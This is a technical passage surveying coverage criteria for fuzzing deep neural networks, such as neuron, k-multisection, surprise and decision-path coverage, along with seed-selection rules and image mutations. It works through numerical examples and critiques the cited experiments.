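They also measured whether coverage correlates with output impartiality, a score that is 1 when a test set's predicted classes are evenly spread and 0 when they are all the same. On generated test sets of 500 images, SNPC's correlation with this score averaged 0.87 over four networks, compared with 0.53 for k-multisection coverage. On sets of 100 images, SNPC's average was 0.61, and its correlation for VGG16 was slightly negative. For ANPC, the paper states average correlations of 0.60 for the smaller sets and 0.89 for the larger, but its figures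 for the individual networks average about 0.30 and 0.49.

SNPC's high correlation is unsurprising because the formula gives each class its own buckets. With ten classes, if the network gives every image in a test set the same answer, coverage can't exceed 10%, however varied the images are. This is useful for a fuzzer that might otherwise keep producing one kind of mistake, but the correlation isn't independent evidence that the paths capture the network's reasoning.

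Measuring SNPC for 1,000 images took 8.8 seconds on SADL-1 and 120 seconds on the ImageNet network. On the same two networks, neuron coverage took 0.7 and 30 seconds, and distance-based surprise coverage took 60 and 173 seconds. These times exclude the preparation that most of the criteria need, which for SNPC and ANPC means tracing a path for every training image. At the ImageNet rate, a fuzzer that tried 100,000 mutated images would need about 3.3 hours to measure SNPC and about 50 minutes to measure neuron coverage.

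### Importance-driven coverage

DeepImportance, a method by Gerasimou and colleagues, also uses relevance propagation but selects neurons from only one layer, usually the last before the output. It adds up each neuron's relevance over the training set and keeps the m neurons with the highest totals, so the important neurons are the same for every input. It then clusters each important neuron's activations on the training data, which gave two to four typical ranges per neuron in their experiments. Importance-driven coverage (IDC) is the share of all combinations of these ranges that the tests reach. Six neurons with two ranges each give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, while all 84 neurons in that layer of LeNet-5 would give about 1.9 × 10²⁵.

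Gerasimou and colleagues checked the choice of neurons by altering the pixels that relevance propagation marked as important. In LeNet-5, the activations of the chosen neurons changed by 4.18 on average, compared with 0.93 for randomly chosen neurons. The zeroing test lacked this comparison with random neurons. However, relevance propagation selected both the pixels and the neurons, so a larger change in the chosen neurons was likely anyway.

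The effect on coverage was much smaller. With six important neurons, LeNet-5's original test set had an IDC of 47.0%. Adding copies with noise in random pixels raised it to 51.1%, and adding copies with noise in important pixels raised it to 52.1%. For Dave-2, a network that steers a car, the figures were 19.1%, 26.0% and 28.5%. Noise in important pixels therefore raised IDC more than noise in random pixels, but only by 1.0 percentage point for LeNet-5 and 2.5 for Dave-2. The choice of layer can make a far bigger difference. On one test set for LeNet-4, another digit classifier, IDC was 33.9% in the first layer and 86.0% in the last hidden layer.

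IDC takes less time to calculate than SNPC, at 13 seconds for the 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and it can record how the important neurons in a layer combine. SNPC covers all the layers and lets the important neurons differ from one input to the next. In Xie and colleagues' tests, IDC rose less steadily with the number of errors, and its correlation with output balance was only 0.23 for the larger test sets. They restrict their criteria to classifiers because, they say, relevance propagation does not support networks that predict a number. But DeepImportance used relevance propagation on Dave-2, which predicts a steering angle, so the obstacle is probably that SNPC and ANPC group paths by predicted class.

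### Whether relevance shows what the network uses

Relevance propagation comes in several versions, and at least one is unreliable. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) points out that one version, LRP-α1β0, highlights the same parts of an image even after the network's weights are replaced with random numbers, so it can't be describing what the network has learned. (The α and β in its name are unrelated to the thresholds above.) Xie and colleagues do not state which version they used.

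The rule that DeepImportance uses is easier to defend. In a ReLU network without bias terms, and with a negligible ε, it assigns each neuron its activation times the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. Khakzar and colleagues chose neurons by the size of this product and found that the resulting explanations changed, as they should, when they randomised the weights of ResNet-50. They compared maps of important pixels, not the paths themselves, so the support for critical decision paths is indirect. A tester can check the paths directly by randomising the weights in a copy of the network and seeing whether the paths change.

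### Whether setting neurons to zero is a fair check

Switching off some neurons can cause others to turn on. The neuron with weights 2 and −1 from the first section is off for the inputs 1 and 3. If a tester sets the second input to zero, the neuron's sum rises from −1 to 2 and it turns on. The network may then reach its usual answer through neurons that were off for the original image.

Khakzar and colleagues designed a pruning procedure that removes active neurons while trying to preserve the network's output. When they pruned VGG16 this way until only 10% of its neurons were left, about 69% of the remaining neurons had been off for the original image. Because they designed the procedure to produce this result, 69% is closer to a worst case than a typical figure. An established pruning method, with its usual starting values, gave about 8%.

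This weakens the zeroing test more than the paths. Critical neurons come from a normal run of the network, and a neuron that is off has no relevance, so it can't enter a path. Zero is also a more natural replacement value for a ReLU neuron than for a pixel. A black pixel may be part of the picture, whereas Khakzar and colleagues argue that a neuron at zero represents the absence of the feature it detects. When they simplify a network to a chosen set of neurons, they hold the others at their original values instead of zeroing them. This keeps the activation pattern unchanged, so no new neurons switch on, but it doesn't test whether the answer depends on the neurons held fixed.

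### Whether a set of neurons in each layer is a path

A critical decision path lists neurons but not the connections between them. Two critical neurons in neighbouring layers might have a weight of zero between them, and a path with ten neurons in each of five layers contains 100,000 possible chains of one neuron per layer. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) defines a path as one such chain and calculates a contribution for each. The contributions of all the chains add up exactly to the change in output between a baseline, such as a blank image, and the actual input.

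The difference matters when chains cancel each other. In a digit classifier with three layers of 128 neurons, Liu and colleagues found a first-layer neuron that was active on images of a 3 but added almost nothing to the score for 3. It affected the score through 128 × 128 = 16,384 chains, whose strong positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled. Relevance is also a net figure, so a critical decision path would probably leave this neuron out. A mutation that upset the balance could then have a large effect through a neuron outside the path.

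For coverage, though, a path does not have to describe the whole computation. It only has to differ when the network decides differently, and the similarity figures suggest that it often does. In SADL-1, paths from the same class were 63% similar and paths from different classes were 39% similar. Some of that gap comes from the method, because relevance for different classes starts from different output scores. But clusters within a single class were also distinct, with 71% similarity inside a cluster and 38% between clusters. Clustering did not help in the ImageNet network, where similarity inside a group stayed at about 55%. Following every chain is impractical, since a digit classifier with 12 layers of 128 neurons has about 10²⁸ of them. Liu and colleagues' search can find the strongest chains without listing the rest, which might make a chain-based criterion feasible for small networks.

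Another weakness of SNPC as a measure of paths is that it counts each layer separately. If one test input fills a bucket in the second layer and another fills a bucket in the fourth, a third input that fills both of those buckets adds no coverage, even if no earlier input combined them. Guo and colleagues describe a 2025 criterion by Shi and colleagues that may recover some information about such combinations. It converts critical decision paths into a Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of moving from each state to the next. It then compares the probabilities for the test data with those for the training data and sorts the differences into buckets.

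## Measuring how much of the network has been exercised

Tracing a critical decision path requires access to the weights and a second pass through the network for every input. Most fuzzers use criteria that take less computation and record activations without following them from layer to layer. The simplest criteria check each neuron separately, while others compare pairs of neurons or the outputs of a whole layer. In the formulas below, T is the test set, |N| is the number of neurons, and φ(x, n) is the output of neuron n for input x.

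### One neuron at a time

Written as a formula, Pei and colleagues' neuron coverage with a threshold t is:

NC = |{n : φ(x, n) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

Suppose a network has four neurons and t is 0.5. One input produces the outputs 0.9, 0.2, 0 and 0.6, and another produces 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. Together they drive the first, second and fourth neurons above the threshold, so coverage is 75%. A third input that turned on only the first and second neurons would follow a new path but add no coverage, because the criterion doesn't record which neurons were on together.

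Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with a range for each neuron. They run the training data through the network and note each neuron's lowest and highest output. K-multisection neuron coverage divides this range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach:

KMNC = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

Suppose two neurons both have outputs ranging from 0 to 1, and each range is divided into k = 4 equal sections. An input that produces outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 reaches the first neuron's first section and the second neuron's fourth. An input that produces 0.6 and 0.2 reaches two more sections, so coverage is 4/8, or 50%. This criterion distinguishes weak from strong activation, but it doesn't track combinations of activations across neurons. An input that produces 0.6 and 0.9 would not raise coverage, although neither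 earlier input produced that combination. Full coverage takes at least k inputs, because each input reaches at most one section per neuron.

Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range. Each neuron has two corner regions, one below its lowest training output and one above its highest:

NBC = (neurons driven below their range + neurons driven above it) / (2 × |N|)

If an input gives the two neurons outputs of 1.2 and 0.5, it reaches one of the four corner regions, so boundary coverage is 25%. A variant, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only the two upper regions, so the same input gives 50%. The lower region is often unreachable in a ReLU network, because a neuron that was off for any training input has a minimum of zero and its output can't be negative. If this holds for every neuron, boundary coverage can't exceed 50%.

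Ma and colleagues found that existing test data mostly exercise the normal ranges. Vekariya and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST, where the original test images reached 76.8% of the sections but only 2.2% of the corner regions. Boundary coverage can therefore reward a fuzzer for activity that ordinary tests rarely cause, but it doesn't distinguish between paths when all the neurons stay within their ranges.

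### Pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers

Sun and colleagues' sign-sign coverage measures a small part of a path directly. They adapted it from a rule in conventional software testing under which tests must show that each condition can affect a decision by itself. In the network version, a neuron in one layer is the condition and a neuron in the next layer is the decision. Two inputs cover the pair if both neurons switch between on and off while every other neuron in the first one's layer stays as it was:

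SSC = (pairs covered) / (all pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers)

The three-neuron network from the section on activation patterns has two such pairs, h₁ with h₃ and h₂ with h₃. The input (1, 0.5) has pattern 111 and (0.6, 0.2) has pattern 010. Between them, h₁ and h₃ switch while h₂ stays on, which covers the first pair. The input (0.5, 0.8) has pattern 100. Between it and (1, 0.5), h₂ and h₃ switch while h₁ stays on, which covers the second pair. Full sign-sign coverage therefore takes three inputs, while full neuron coverage takes one, but the three inputs exercise only three of the seven possible paths. The criterion also misses anything that involves more than two layers. The neurons that stay on can still change in value, so a covered pair doesn't prove that one neuron switched the other.

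The condition is hard to meet in a large network. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a mutation would have to switch one neuron without changing the state of the other 4,095. The tester also has to compare tests in pairs, and 10,000 tests make nearly 50 million pairs. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) found the calculation infeasible on modern networks. Odena and Goodfellow say that convolutional networks require a special version, and that there is no obvious extension to networks with attention or with connections that skip layers.

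### Distances between activation vectors

TensorFuzz instead treats the outputs of a chosen layer as a single list of numbers, called an activation vector. A new vector a counts as new coverage if its nearest stored neighbour b is more than a distance L away:

minimum over stored b of ‖a − b‖ > L

Here ‖a − b‖ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose the fuzzer has stored the logits (2, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 1), and a mutated image gives (2.3, 0.6, 0). The distance to the first is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the second is much further away. The fuzzer keeps the image if L = 0.4 and discards it if L = 1.

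This criterion responds to new combinations of outputs, but only in the chosen layer. If the tester tracks only the logits, two inputs with the same logits count as the same, even if their activations in earlier layers differ. The number of vectors kept also depends on the order of the tests. With L = 1 and a single neuron, the outputs 0, 1.2 and 0.6 count as two new vectors in that order, but only one if 0.6 comes first. This order dependence is tolerable in fuzzing, but it makes the count a poor way to compare two finished test sets.

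Surprise coverage measures distance from the training data instead of from earlier tests. In the distance-based version, the tester finds the nearest training vector in the input's predicted class and then the distance from that training vector to the nearest one in any other class. The surprise score is the first distance divided by the second. If the distances are 3 and 6, the score is 0.5. The range from 0 to an upper limit U is then divided into k buckets:

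surprise coverage = (buckets containing at least one test's score) / k

With U = 2 and ten buckets, a score of 0.5 falls in the third bucket, so this test alone gives 10% coverage.

There are two other common scores. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training vectors fill the area around the input and takes the negative logarithm of that density. The Mahalanobis version measures the distance from the average vector μ of the predicted class, adjusted for how much each output normally varies:

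score = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each neuron's output and the covariance of each pair. If two neurons vary independently with variances 4 and 0.25, an input that moves their outputs 2 and 1 away from their averages scores 2²/4 + 1²/0.25 = 5. The smaller deviation contributes four times as much as the larger one because that neuron normally varies less.

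All three versions reduce an input to one number, so two inputs can share a bucket even if their activations differ from the training data in different ways. Vekariya and colleagues' fuzzer keeps a mutated image if it scores higher than its parent, regardless of which bucket it falls in. This steadily pushes the search away from the training data, but the fuzzer could discard an image that fills an empty bucket if it doesn't score higher than its parent.

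### The spread of a layer's outputs

Yuan and colleagues designed Neural Coverage, or NLC, to avoid thresholds and buckets altogether. For each layer they calculate the covariance matrix of the neurons' outputs over the test set, add up the absolute values of its entries, and divide by the square of the number of neurons m:

NLC of a layer = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

A network's NLC is the sum of its layers' NLCs. For example, a layer might have three neurons, each with a variance of 4. If the covariance is 1 between the first and second neurons, 1 between the second and third, and 0 between the first and third, the entries of the covariance matrix add up to 12 + 4 = 16. The layer's NLC is this sum divided by the number of entries, which is 16/9, or about 1.78.

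Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* to show that the sum can miss differences in how neurons vary together. If only the first and third neurons are related, with a covariance of 2, the sum is again 16. They suggest using the determinant of the matrix instead, which is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. However, a single neuron with a constant output makes the determinant zero, no matter how much the others vary.

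Their more serious objection is that NLC can fall as the test set grows. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set exercises everything the smaller one did. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by updating the value only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, the value rises to 25 and then to 62.5 if the 5 and −5 come first, but stays at 100 if the 10 and −10 do. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found that the lowest NLC was up to 10.42% below the highest on ImageNet and up to 4.22% below on CIFAR-10.

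NLC also has no maximum, so its value can't show how much remains to be tested. It covers every layer, but Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplied over 89% of the total in each of their networks. NLC therefore mostly measured how widely the final outputs varied, and reflected little of how the earlier layers produced them.

*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) uses a simpler measure of spread. The tester averages the training vectors of each class to find its centre, then measures how far the test inputs of that class lie from it:

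LSCDᵢ = average of ‖s − cᵢ‖ over the test vectors s of class i

LSCD = average of LSCDᵢ over all classes

If three pictures of cats lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from their centre and two pictures of dogs both lie at 4 from theirs, the class values are 2 and 4, and LSCD is 3. A test set whose LSCD is close to that of the training data leaves the outlying regions untested. As with surprise coverage, inputs that move away from the centre in different directions can count the same.

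Vekariya and colleagues cite NLC's lack of monotonicity (a guarantee that coverage never falls when tests are added) as a reason to look for alternatives. But class dispersion has the same weakness because it is an average. Adding a picture of a dog at distance 1, for example, would lower it from 3 to 2.5. Their fuzzer avoids the problem by comparing each mutated image with its parent rather than with the whole set. Class dispersion has no maximum either. On German traffic signs, it rose from 55.7 for the original test set to over 190 for the fuzzed images.

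### Criteria that fill up and criteria that count everything

Odena and Goodfellow wanted a criterion that is hard to exhaust but still rewards gradual progress. Neuron coverage is often easy to exhaust. They report that Sun and colleagues used 25 randomly chosen MNIST images to bring it close to 100% for a digit classifier.

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Yuan and colleagues measured it in BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of a requested class. With a threshold of 0.25, 32,000 inputs spread over ten classes gave 99.97% coverage, and 3,200 inputs from a single class gave 99.95%. With a threshold of 0.75, the figures were 86.7% and 76.9%, which leaves some room for coverage to rise when new classes are added.

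A criterion can also fail in the opposite way, by counting almost every input as new. Top-k pattern coverage, another DeepGauge criterion, records which k neurons in each layer have the highest outputs and counts the different patterns. With k = 10, Yuan and colleagues found 10,000 patterns in 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They then made 100,000 noisy copies of just 100 of the images and found 100,000 patterns. A fuzzer using this setting would keep every noisy copy. The nearest-neighbour criterion can fail in the same way if L is too small. A distance of 10 suited a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet every input counted as new at that distance, so Yuan and colleagues had to multiply it by 100.

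Noise also strongly affects k-multisection coverage. With ten sections per neuron, the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set raised ResNet50's coverage by 8.9 percentage points over the training data, while 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images raised it by 40.0. Yuan and colleagues conclude that such criteria measure quantity more than diversity, but quantity can't explain this result because the two sets were the same size. Kim and colleagues reply that noisy copies may be diverse in how the network processes them. The extra coverage is real for a tester who wants new internal activity, but misleading for one who wants varied subjects.

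### Running times

Vekariya and colleagues timed fuzzing campaigns of 15,000 iterations on one desktop computer, using four image datasets and 1,500 sections per neuron for k-multisection coverage. The table gives the averages over the four datasets:

| Criterion | Average time | Relative to class dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| Latent space class dispersion | 128 minutes | 1 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 148 minutes | 1.16 |
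| Mahalanobis surprise | 152 minutes | 1.19 |
| Neuron coverage | about 18.6 hours | 8.71 |
| K-multisection coverage | 2 days 4 hours 29 minutes | 24.6 |

Network size had a strong effect that the averages don't show. On MNIST, with the small LeNet-5 network, neuron coverage took 184 minutes and class dispersion took 112. On CIFAR-100, with the much larger VGG-16, neuron coverage took 2,406 minutes, k-multisection coverage took 9,354 and class dispersion took only 126.

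Much of this gap probably comes from the number of neurons monitored for each criterion. Vekariya and colleagues calculated class dispersion and surprise from the final layer alone, which has between 10 and 100 outputs in their networks, but monitored every trainable neuron for the other criteria. Neuron coverage would presumably also be fast to calculate for the final layer alone.

Running time also depends on how the criteria are programmed. Yuan and colleagues found that most published code for these criteria used loops, and that calculating coverage took over 80% of testing time. Rewriting the calculations as matrix operations made them more than 100 times faster. With the faster code, most criteria took several minutes to assess an ImageNet test set, while distance-based surprise took over 12 hours because it compares each test with a million training vectors. The FuzzInsight figures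 are therefore a good guide to that fuzzer's running time, but a weaker one to the running time of the criteria themselves.

### Raising one criterion tends to raise others

Vekariya and colleagues also checked whether fuzzing for one criterion raises coverage under the others, an effect they call cross-coverage. For CIFAR-100, they compared the original test set with the misclassified images from seven fuzzing campaigns, each guided by a different criterion. Neuron coverage was 44.9% for the original images and 62.4% to 66.2% for the fuzzed ones, depending on the campaign. K-multisection coverage rose from 61.9% to between 74.9% and 79.8%, and boundary coverage from 2.0% to between 15.8% and 24.4%.

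Oddly, the campaign guided by neuron coverage reached 63.1% neuron coverage, while the one guided by class dispersion reached 66.2%. This suggests that most of the coverage came from something the campaigns had in common. They all applied mutations such as fog, blur and brightness changes, but none ran without a coverage criterion, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the guidance from that of the mutations.

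Two of the surprise criteria were exceptions. On traffic signs, distance-based surprise coverage fell from 84.7% to between 45.2% and 60.7%, and likelihood-based coverage fell from 49.1% to between 22.7% and 34.3%. Both also fell on house numbers. A likely reason is that nearly all the fuzzed images lie far from the training data, so the low buckets that ordinary images fill stay empty. A tester who monitors one activation-based criterion can expect the others to rise with it, but surprise coverage may not.

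### Choosing a criterion

The criteria differ in what the tester has to supply and in whether they have a maximum:

| Criterion | Needs training data | Settings to choose | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | No | Threshold | 100% |
| K-multisection | Yes | Number of sections | 100% |
| Boundary | Yes | None | 100%, often less in practice |
| Sign-sign | No | None | 100% |
| Nearest neighbour | No | Layer, distance L | None |
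| Surprise | Yes | Layer, upper limit, number of buckets | 100% |
| NLC | Optional | None | None |
| Class dispersion | Yes | Layer | None |

A tester who can read only the logits can use the nearest-neighbour distance. A tester who also has the training data can use surprise coverage and class dispersion. The criteria that track individual neurons across the network require access to the hidden layers.

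Tracking every neuron is practical for a small network. With 1,500 sections per neuron, LeNet-5 has 402,000 sections to track. ResNet50 would have 141 million, so it would be better to use fewer sections or monitor only a few layers. Mahalanobis surprise has a different limit, because it stores a covariance matrix for every class. With 1,000 classes and a layer of 4,096 neurons, the matrices hold about 16.8 billion numbers, or 67 gigabytes at four bytes each. Class dispersion would need only 1,000 vectors for the same layer.

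The choice of criterion depends as much on the purpose of the test as on the computation required. K-multisection coverage suits a search within the normal range of activity, while boundary coverage or class dispersion suits a search for inputs unlike the training data. To decide when to stop, the tester needs a criterion with a maximum, even if the tests can't reach 100%. To compare finished test sets, the tester needs a criterion whose result doesn't depend on the order of the tests, which rules out NLC and the nearest-neighbour count. Kim and colleagues also recommend reporting each layer separately, so that one layer's result doesn't obscure the others. If the aim is to exercise different paths, recording the activation pattern of a few chosen layers is more direct than any of these criteria, and SNPC or ANPC is an option for a small classifier whose weights are available.

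With any criterion, a trial of a few hundred mutations will show whether the settings suit the network. If the fuzzer keeps almost none of the mutated inputs, the threshold is probably too low or the distance L too large. If it keeps nearly all of them even after the first hundred or so, the sections are too fine or L is too small. Neither result indicates whether the network has faults, and higher coverage may or may not reveal them.

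## Running the fuzzing loop: choosing seeds, changing them and keeping the useful ones

With a coverage criterion chosen, the tester can set up the loop. Published fuzzers differ in the details, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. Put the initial seeds in the corpus.
2. If the criterion needs reference values from the training data, calculate and store them.
3. Choose a seed from the corpus.
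4. Mutate it, and discard the result if it breaks the limits on how far an input may change.
5. Run the network on the mutated input and record its answer and activations.
6. If the oracle counts the answer as a failure, save the input in a separate list.
7. If the answer is not a failure but the input adds coverage, add the input to the corpus.
8. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out or the corpus is empty.

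Vekariya and colleagues started only from images that the network classified correctly, because a misclassified image is already a known failure. They used every such image in each test set, from 7,400 for CIFAR-100 to 24,166 for house numbers. Most earlier studies took a random sample. For DeepHunter, Xie and colleagues started with 1,000 images for each smaller dataset and 500 for ImageNet.

The budget can be a number of iterations or a length of time. In every campaign Vekariya and colleagues ran, coverage leveled off within 15,000 iterations. Xie and colleagues set each run to last 24 hours.

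Fuzzers differ most in what they return to the corpus. DeepHunter mutates images in batches and keeps or discards each batch as a whole, so an uninformative image can stay because another image in its batch added coverage. DeepHunter also leaves failures out of the corpus. TensorFuzz keeps any input that adds coverage, even if it is also a failure. Other fuzzers could return every failure to the corpus, which leads to more searching near each failure but can fill the results with near copies.

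### Choosing the next seed

The simplest rule is to give every seed the same chance. Odena and Goodfellow found that this worked acceptably in TensorFuzz, but that favouring recent additions was faster. At time t, their rule chooses seed k, which joined the corpus at time tₖ, with probability

p(k) = e^(tₖ − t) / Σⱼ e^(tⱼ − t)

Suppose the corpus holds three seeds, added at times 7, 9 and 10, and the time is now 10. Their weights are e⁻³ = 0.050, e⁻¹ = 0.368 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 1.418. The fuzzer therefore picks the oldest seed 3.5% of the time, the middle one 25.9% and the newest 70.5%.

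Odena and Goodfellow reason that a recent seed is more likely to lead to new coverage, but that this advantage fades with time. In the formula, though, all the weights shrink by the same factor over time, so the probabilities change only when a new seed arrives. If the fuzzer stops finding new coverage, it will keep choosing the same seed about 70% of the time. The initial seeds also quickly become unlikely to be chosen. If the fuzzer adds one seed per unit of time, then after 15 additions even 10,000 initial seeds would together receive only about 0.2% of the choices.

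DeepHunter's rule instead favours seeds that the fuzzer has rarely used. If g is the number of times it has already mutated a seed, the selection probability is

P = 1 − g/γ while g < (1 − p_min) × γ, and P = p_min after that

The tester sets γ, which controls how fast the probability falls, and p_min, its minimum. With γ = 20 and p_min = 0.2, a new seed has P = 1, a seed used five times has P = 0.75, and any seed used 16 times or more has P = 0.2. These values don't add up to 1 over the corpus, so P is best read as the chance that the fuzzer accepts a seed when it considers that seed. DeepHunter applies the rule to whole batches, while Vekariya and colleagues apply it to single images.

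DeepHunter also decides how many mutations each chosen image gets. It favours images with a high mutation potential, meaning that they can still change a good deal before reaching the limit:

mutation potential = β × 255 × (number of pixels) − (total change so far)

Here β is the largest change allowed per pixel, as a fraction of the full range from 0 to 255. For a digit image of 784 pixels and β = 0.2, the total allowance is 39,984. If earlier mutations have changed the pixels by 10,000 in total, about three quarters of the allowance remains.

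Vekariya and colleagues point out that DeepHunter's rule can let one seed take up much of the budget if its descendants keep adding coverage. The rule counts the uses of each mutated image separately, so every new descendant starts at zero. Their alternative, Equalized Sampling, counts how often the fuzzer has mutated anything descended from each initial seed. When the fuzzer takes an image from the queue, it skips that image if the count for its initial seed is above a maximum, set to 100 by default.

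### How many seeds lead to a failure

To compare these rules, Vekariya and colleagues measured the share of initial seeds that led to at least one failure. The share averaged 77.58% over four image datasets for Equalized Sampling, 64.61% for DeepHunter's rule and 6.99% for TensorFuzz's. The TensorFuzz figure comes from a simplified version of its rule, in which the fuzzer chooses at random among the five newest seeds and one drawn from the whole queue. Five choices in six therefore go to the newest seeds, which would explain the low share. TensorFuzz's exact formula might give a different result.

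Equalized Sampling's advantage over DeepHunter's rule varied a lot between datasets. The shares were 83.10% and 65.00% on traffic signs, but almost equal on house numbers, at 48.82% and 48.10%. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many of the house-number seeds fail to trigger new coverage whichever rule the fuzzer follows. The budget of 15,000 iterations may also have been too small, since it can reach at most 62% of the 24,166 seeds if each iteration uses one.

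The maximum count probably isn't the main reason for the improvement either. With a maximum of 100, a fuzzer could still spend all 15,000 iterations on only about 150 initial seeds. Setting the maximum anywhere between 50 and 250 changed the share by only about one percentage point. Vekariya and colleagues conclude that having a maximum matters more than its exact value, but it seems at least as likely that the benefit comes from working through the queue in order. A tester could check this by removing the maximum.

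A low share means that the failures come from a small part of the test data. The fuzzer may never have tried the other seeds, so a low share doesn't show that the network handles them well. A high share doesn't prove that the search was thorough either, since strong enough fog would make almost any seed lead to a failure. Recording how many initial seeds the fuzzer has mutated makes a low share easier to interpret. Suppose 7% of the initial seeds led to failures. If the fuzzer mutated 95% of the initial seeds, the network handled most of them without a failure, but if it mutated only 10%, most of the test data is still untested.

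### Changing an image or a text

TensorFuzz has two mutations for images. One adds random noise to every pixel, with a strength that the tester chooses. The other also adds noise but limits how much any pixel can differ from its value in the initial seed (a limit on the L∞ norm of the change). Because the limit is relative to the initial seed and not the latest version, many small mutations can't add up to a large one. After either mutation, the fuzzer changes any out-of-range pixel value to the nearest valid one. For text, TensorFuzz deletes, inserts or replaces one character at a random position.

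DeepHunter uses eight image transformations. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move the pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). The fuzzer may move the pixels only once in any chain of mutations, because a second rotation or shear could make the image unrecognisable. It may change pixel values repeatedly, within these limits:

- If fewer than α × (number of pixels) have changed, each may take any value.
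- Otherwise, no pixel may change by β × 255 or more.

With α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, up to 15 pixels of a digit image can change by any amount. If more than 15 change, each must change by less than 51. DeepHunter measures these changes against the initial seed until a transformation, such as a rotation, moves the pixels. After that, it measures them against the moved image. Otherwise, a rotated digit would seem to have changed nearly everywhere, even though every stroke is intact. If a random transformation breaks the limits, the fuzzer tries another, up to a set number of attempts.

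Vekariya and colleagues alter images in ways that a car's camera might encounter, including fog, rain, motion blur, zoom blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. They do not strictly limit how much the pixels can change.

### The case for and against strict limits

Limiting how much the fuzzer changes a seed helps keep the correct answer the same. According to Xie and colleagues, larger changes produce more failures but also more meaningless images. A numerical limit takes little computation to check and lets testers compare fuzzers under the same limit.

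Vekariya and colleagues object that such limits suit adversarial examples better than ordinary conditions. Fog or a change in lighting affects nearly every pixel, often by a large amount, without changing what the picture shows. With the settings above, brightening a whole photograph by 60 out of 255 breaks the limit, although a person could usually still recognise it. The limits can also be too loose. Changing fifteen freely chosen pixels might close the gap at the top of a handwritten 4 and make it look like a 9.

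Limiting pixel change is therefore reasonable for noise but works poorly for weather and lighting. For those, the tester could set a maximum strength for each effect and have people check a sample of the most heavily altered images. Without either safeguard, the fuzzer may find many failures only because it has distorted the images too much.

### Planning mutations instead of choosing them at random

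TensorFuzz and DeepHunter use coverage to help decide which inputs to keep, but they pick each mutation at random. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) also uses coverage to choose the mutations. It divides an image into nine regions and treats the choice of mutations as a two-player game. One player picks a region, and the other picks a change in contrast, brightness or blur for it. The reward is the increase in coverage, and the game ends if the image breaks DeepHunter's limits.

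The fuzzer plays this game with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to look for good sequences of moves. Each branch of the tree is a choice of region or mutation. The fuzzer follows promising branches, adds a new one, completes the move at random and measures the coverage. It then updates the average reward of every branch it followed. To choose between branches, it calculates

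score = v + e × √(ln N / n)

where v is the branch's average reward, n is the number of times the fuzzer has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the point where the branches split. The constant e sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely tried. Suppose N = 20 and e = 1. A branch with an average reward of 0.5 from 15 tries scores 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and one with an average of 0.3 from 5 tries scores 0.3 + 0.77 = 1.07. The fuzzer tries the second branch next because it knows less about it.

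In the 2019 experiments, each fuzzer had a target of about 1,000 inputs that raised coverage. On LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, DeepSmartFuzzer's inputs added 205 new activation vectors under TensorFuzz's nearest-neighbour criterion, compared with 29 for DeepHunter's. On a CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 42 and 16. DeepSmartFuzzer's lead was much smaller for k-multisection coverage, which rose by 2.91 percentage points on LeNet-1, compared with 2.34 for DeepHunter. DeepHunter did slightly better for boundary coverage on LeNet-4.

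These comparisons are fairer on the number of inputs than on time. Demir and colleagues first gave each fuzzer two hours, then extended the limit to between 6 and 24 hours for runs that were still making progress. DeepSmartFuzzer needed extensions in several cases, while DeepHunter never did. DeepHunter's code was not public, so Demir and colleagues wrote their own version. TensorFuzz did far worse than either, but it often ran out of time after producing almost no inputs. The experiments show that planning can gain more coverage per input, but they don't show that it gains more per hour.

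A search that targets one coverage criterion may neglect another. In *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) tried to raise k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage and strong neuron activation coverage together. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. Each candidate is a list of numbers that specifies which regions of an image to change, which mutation to apply to each region, and how strongly to apply it.

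The algorithm compares candidates on each of the three criteria separately. It discards a candidate only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. For example, if three candidates raise the criteria by (3, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1), the algorithm discards the second because the first beats it, and keeps the first and third because neither beats the other. Changing several regions at once often produced candidates that broke the limits on pixel change. For some of these, the fuzzer switches to Monte Carlo tree search and changes one region at a time.

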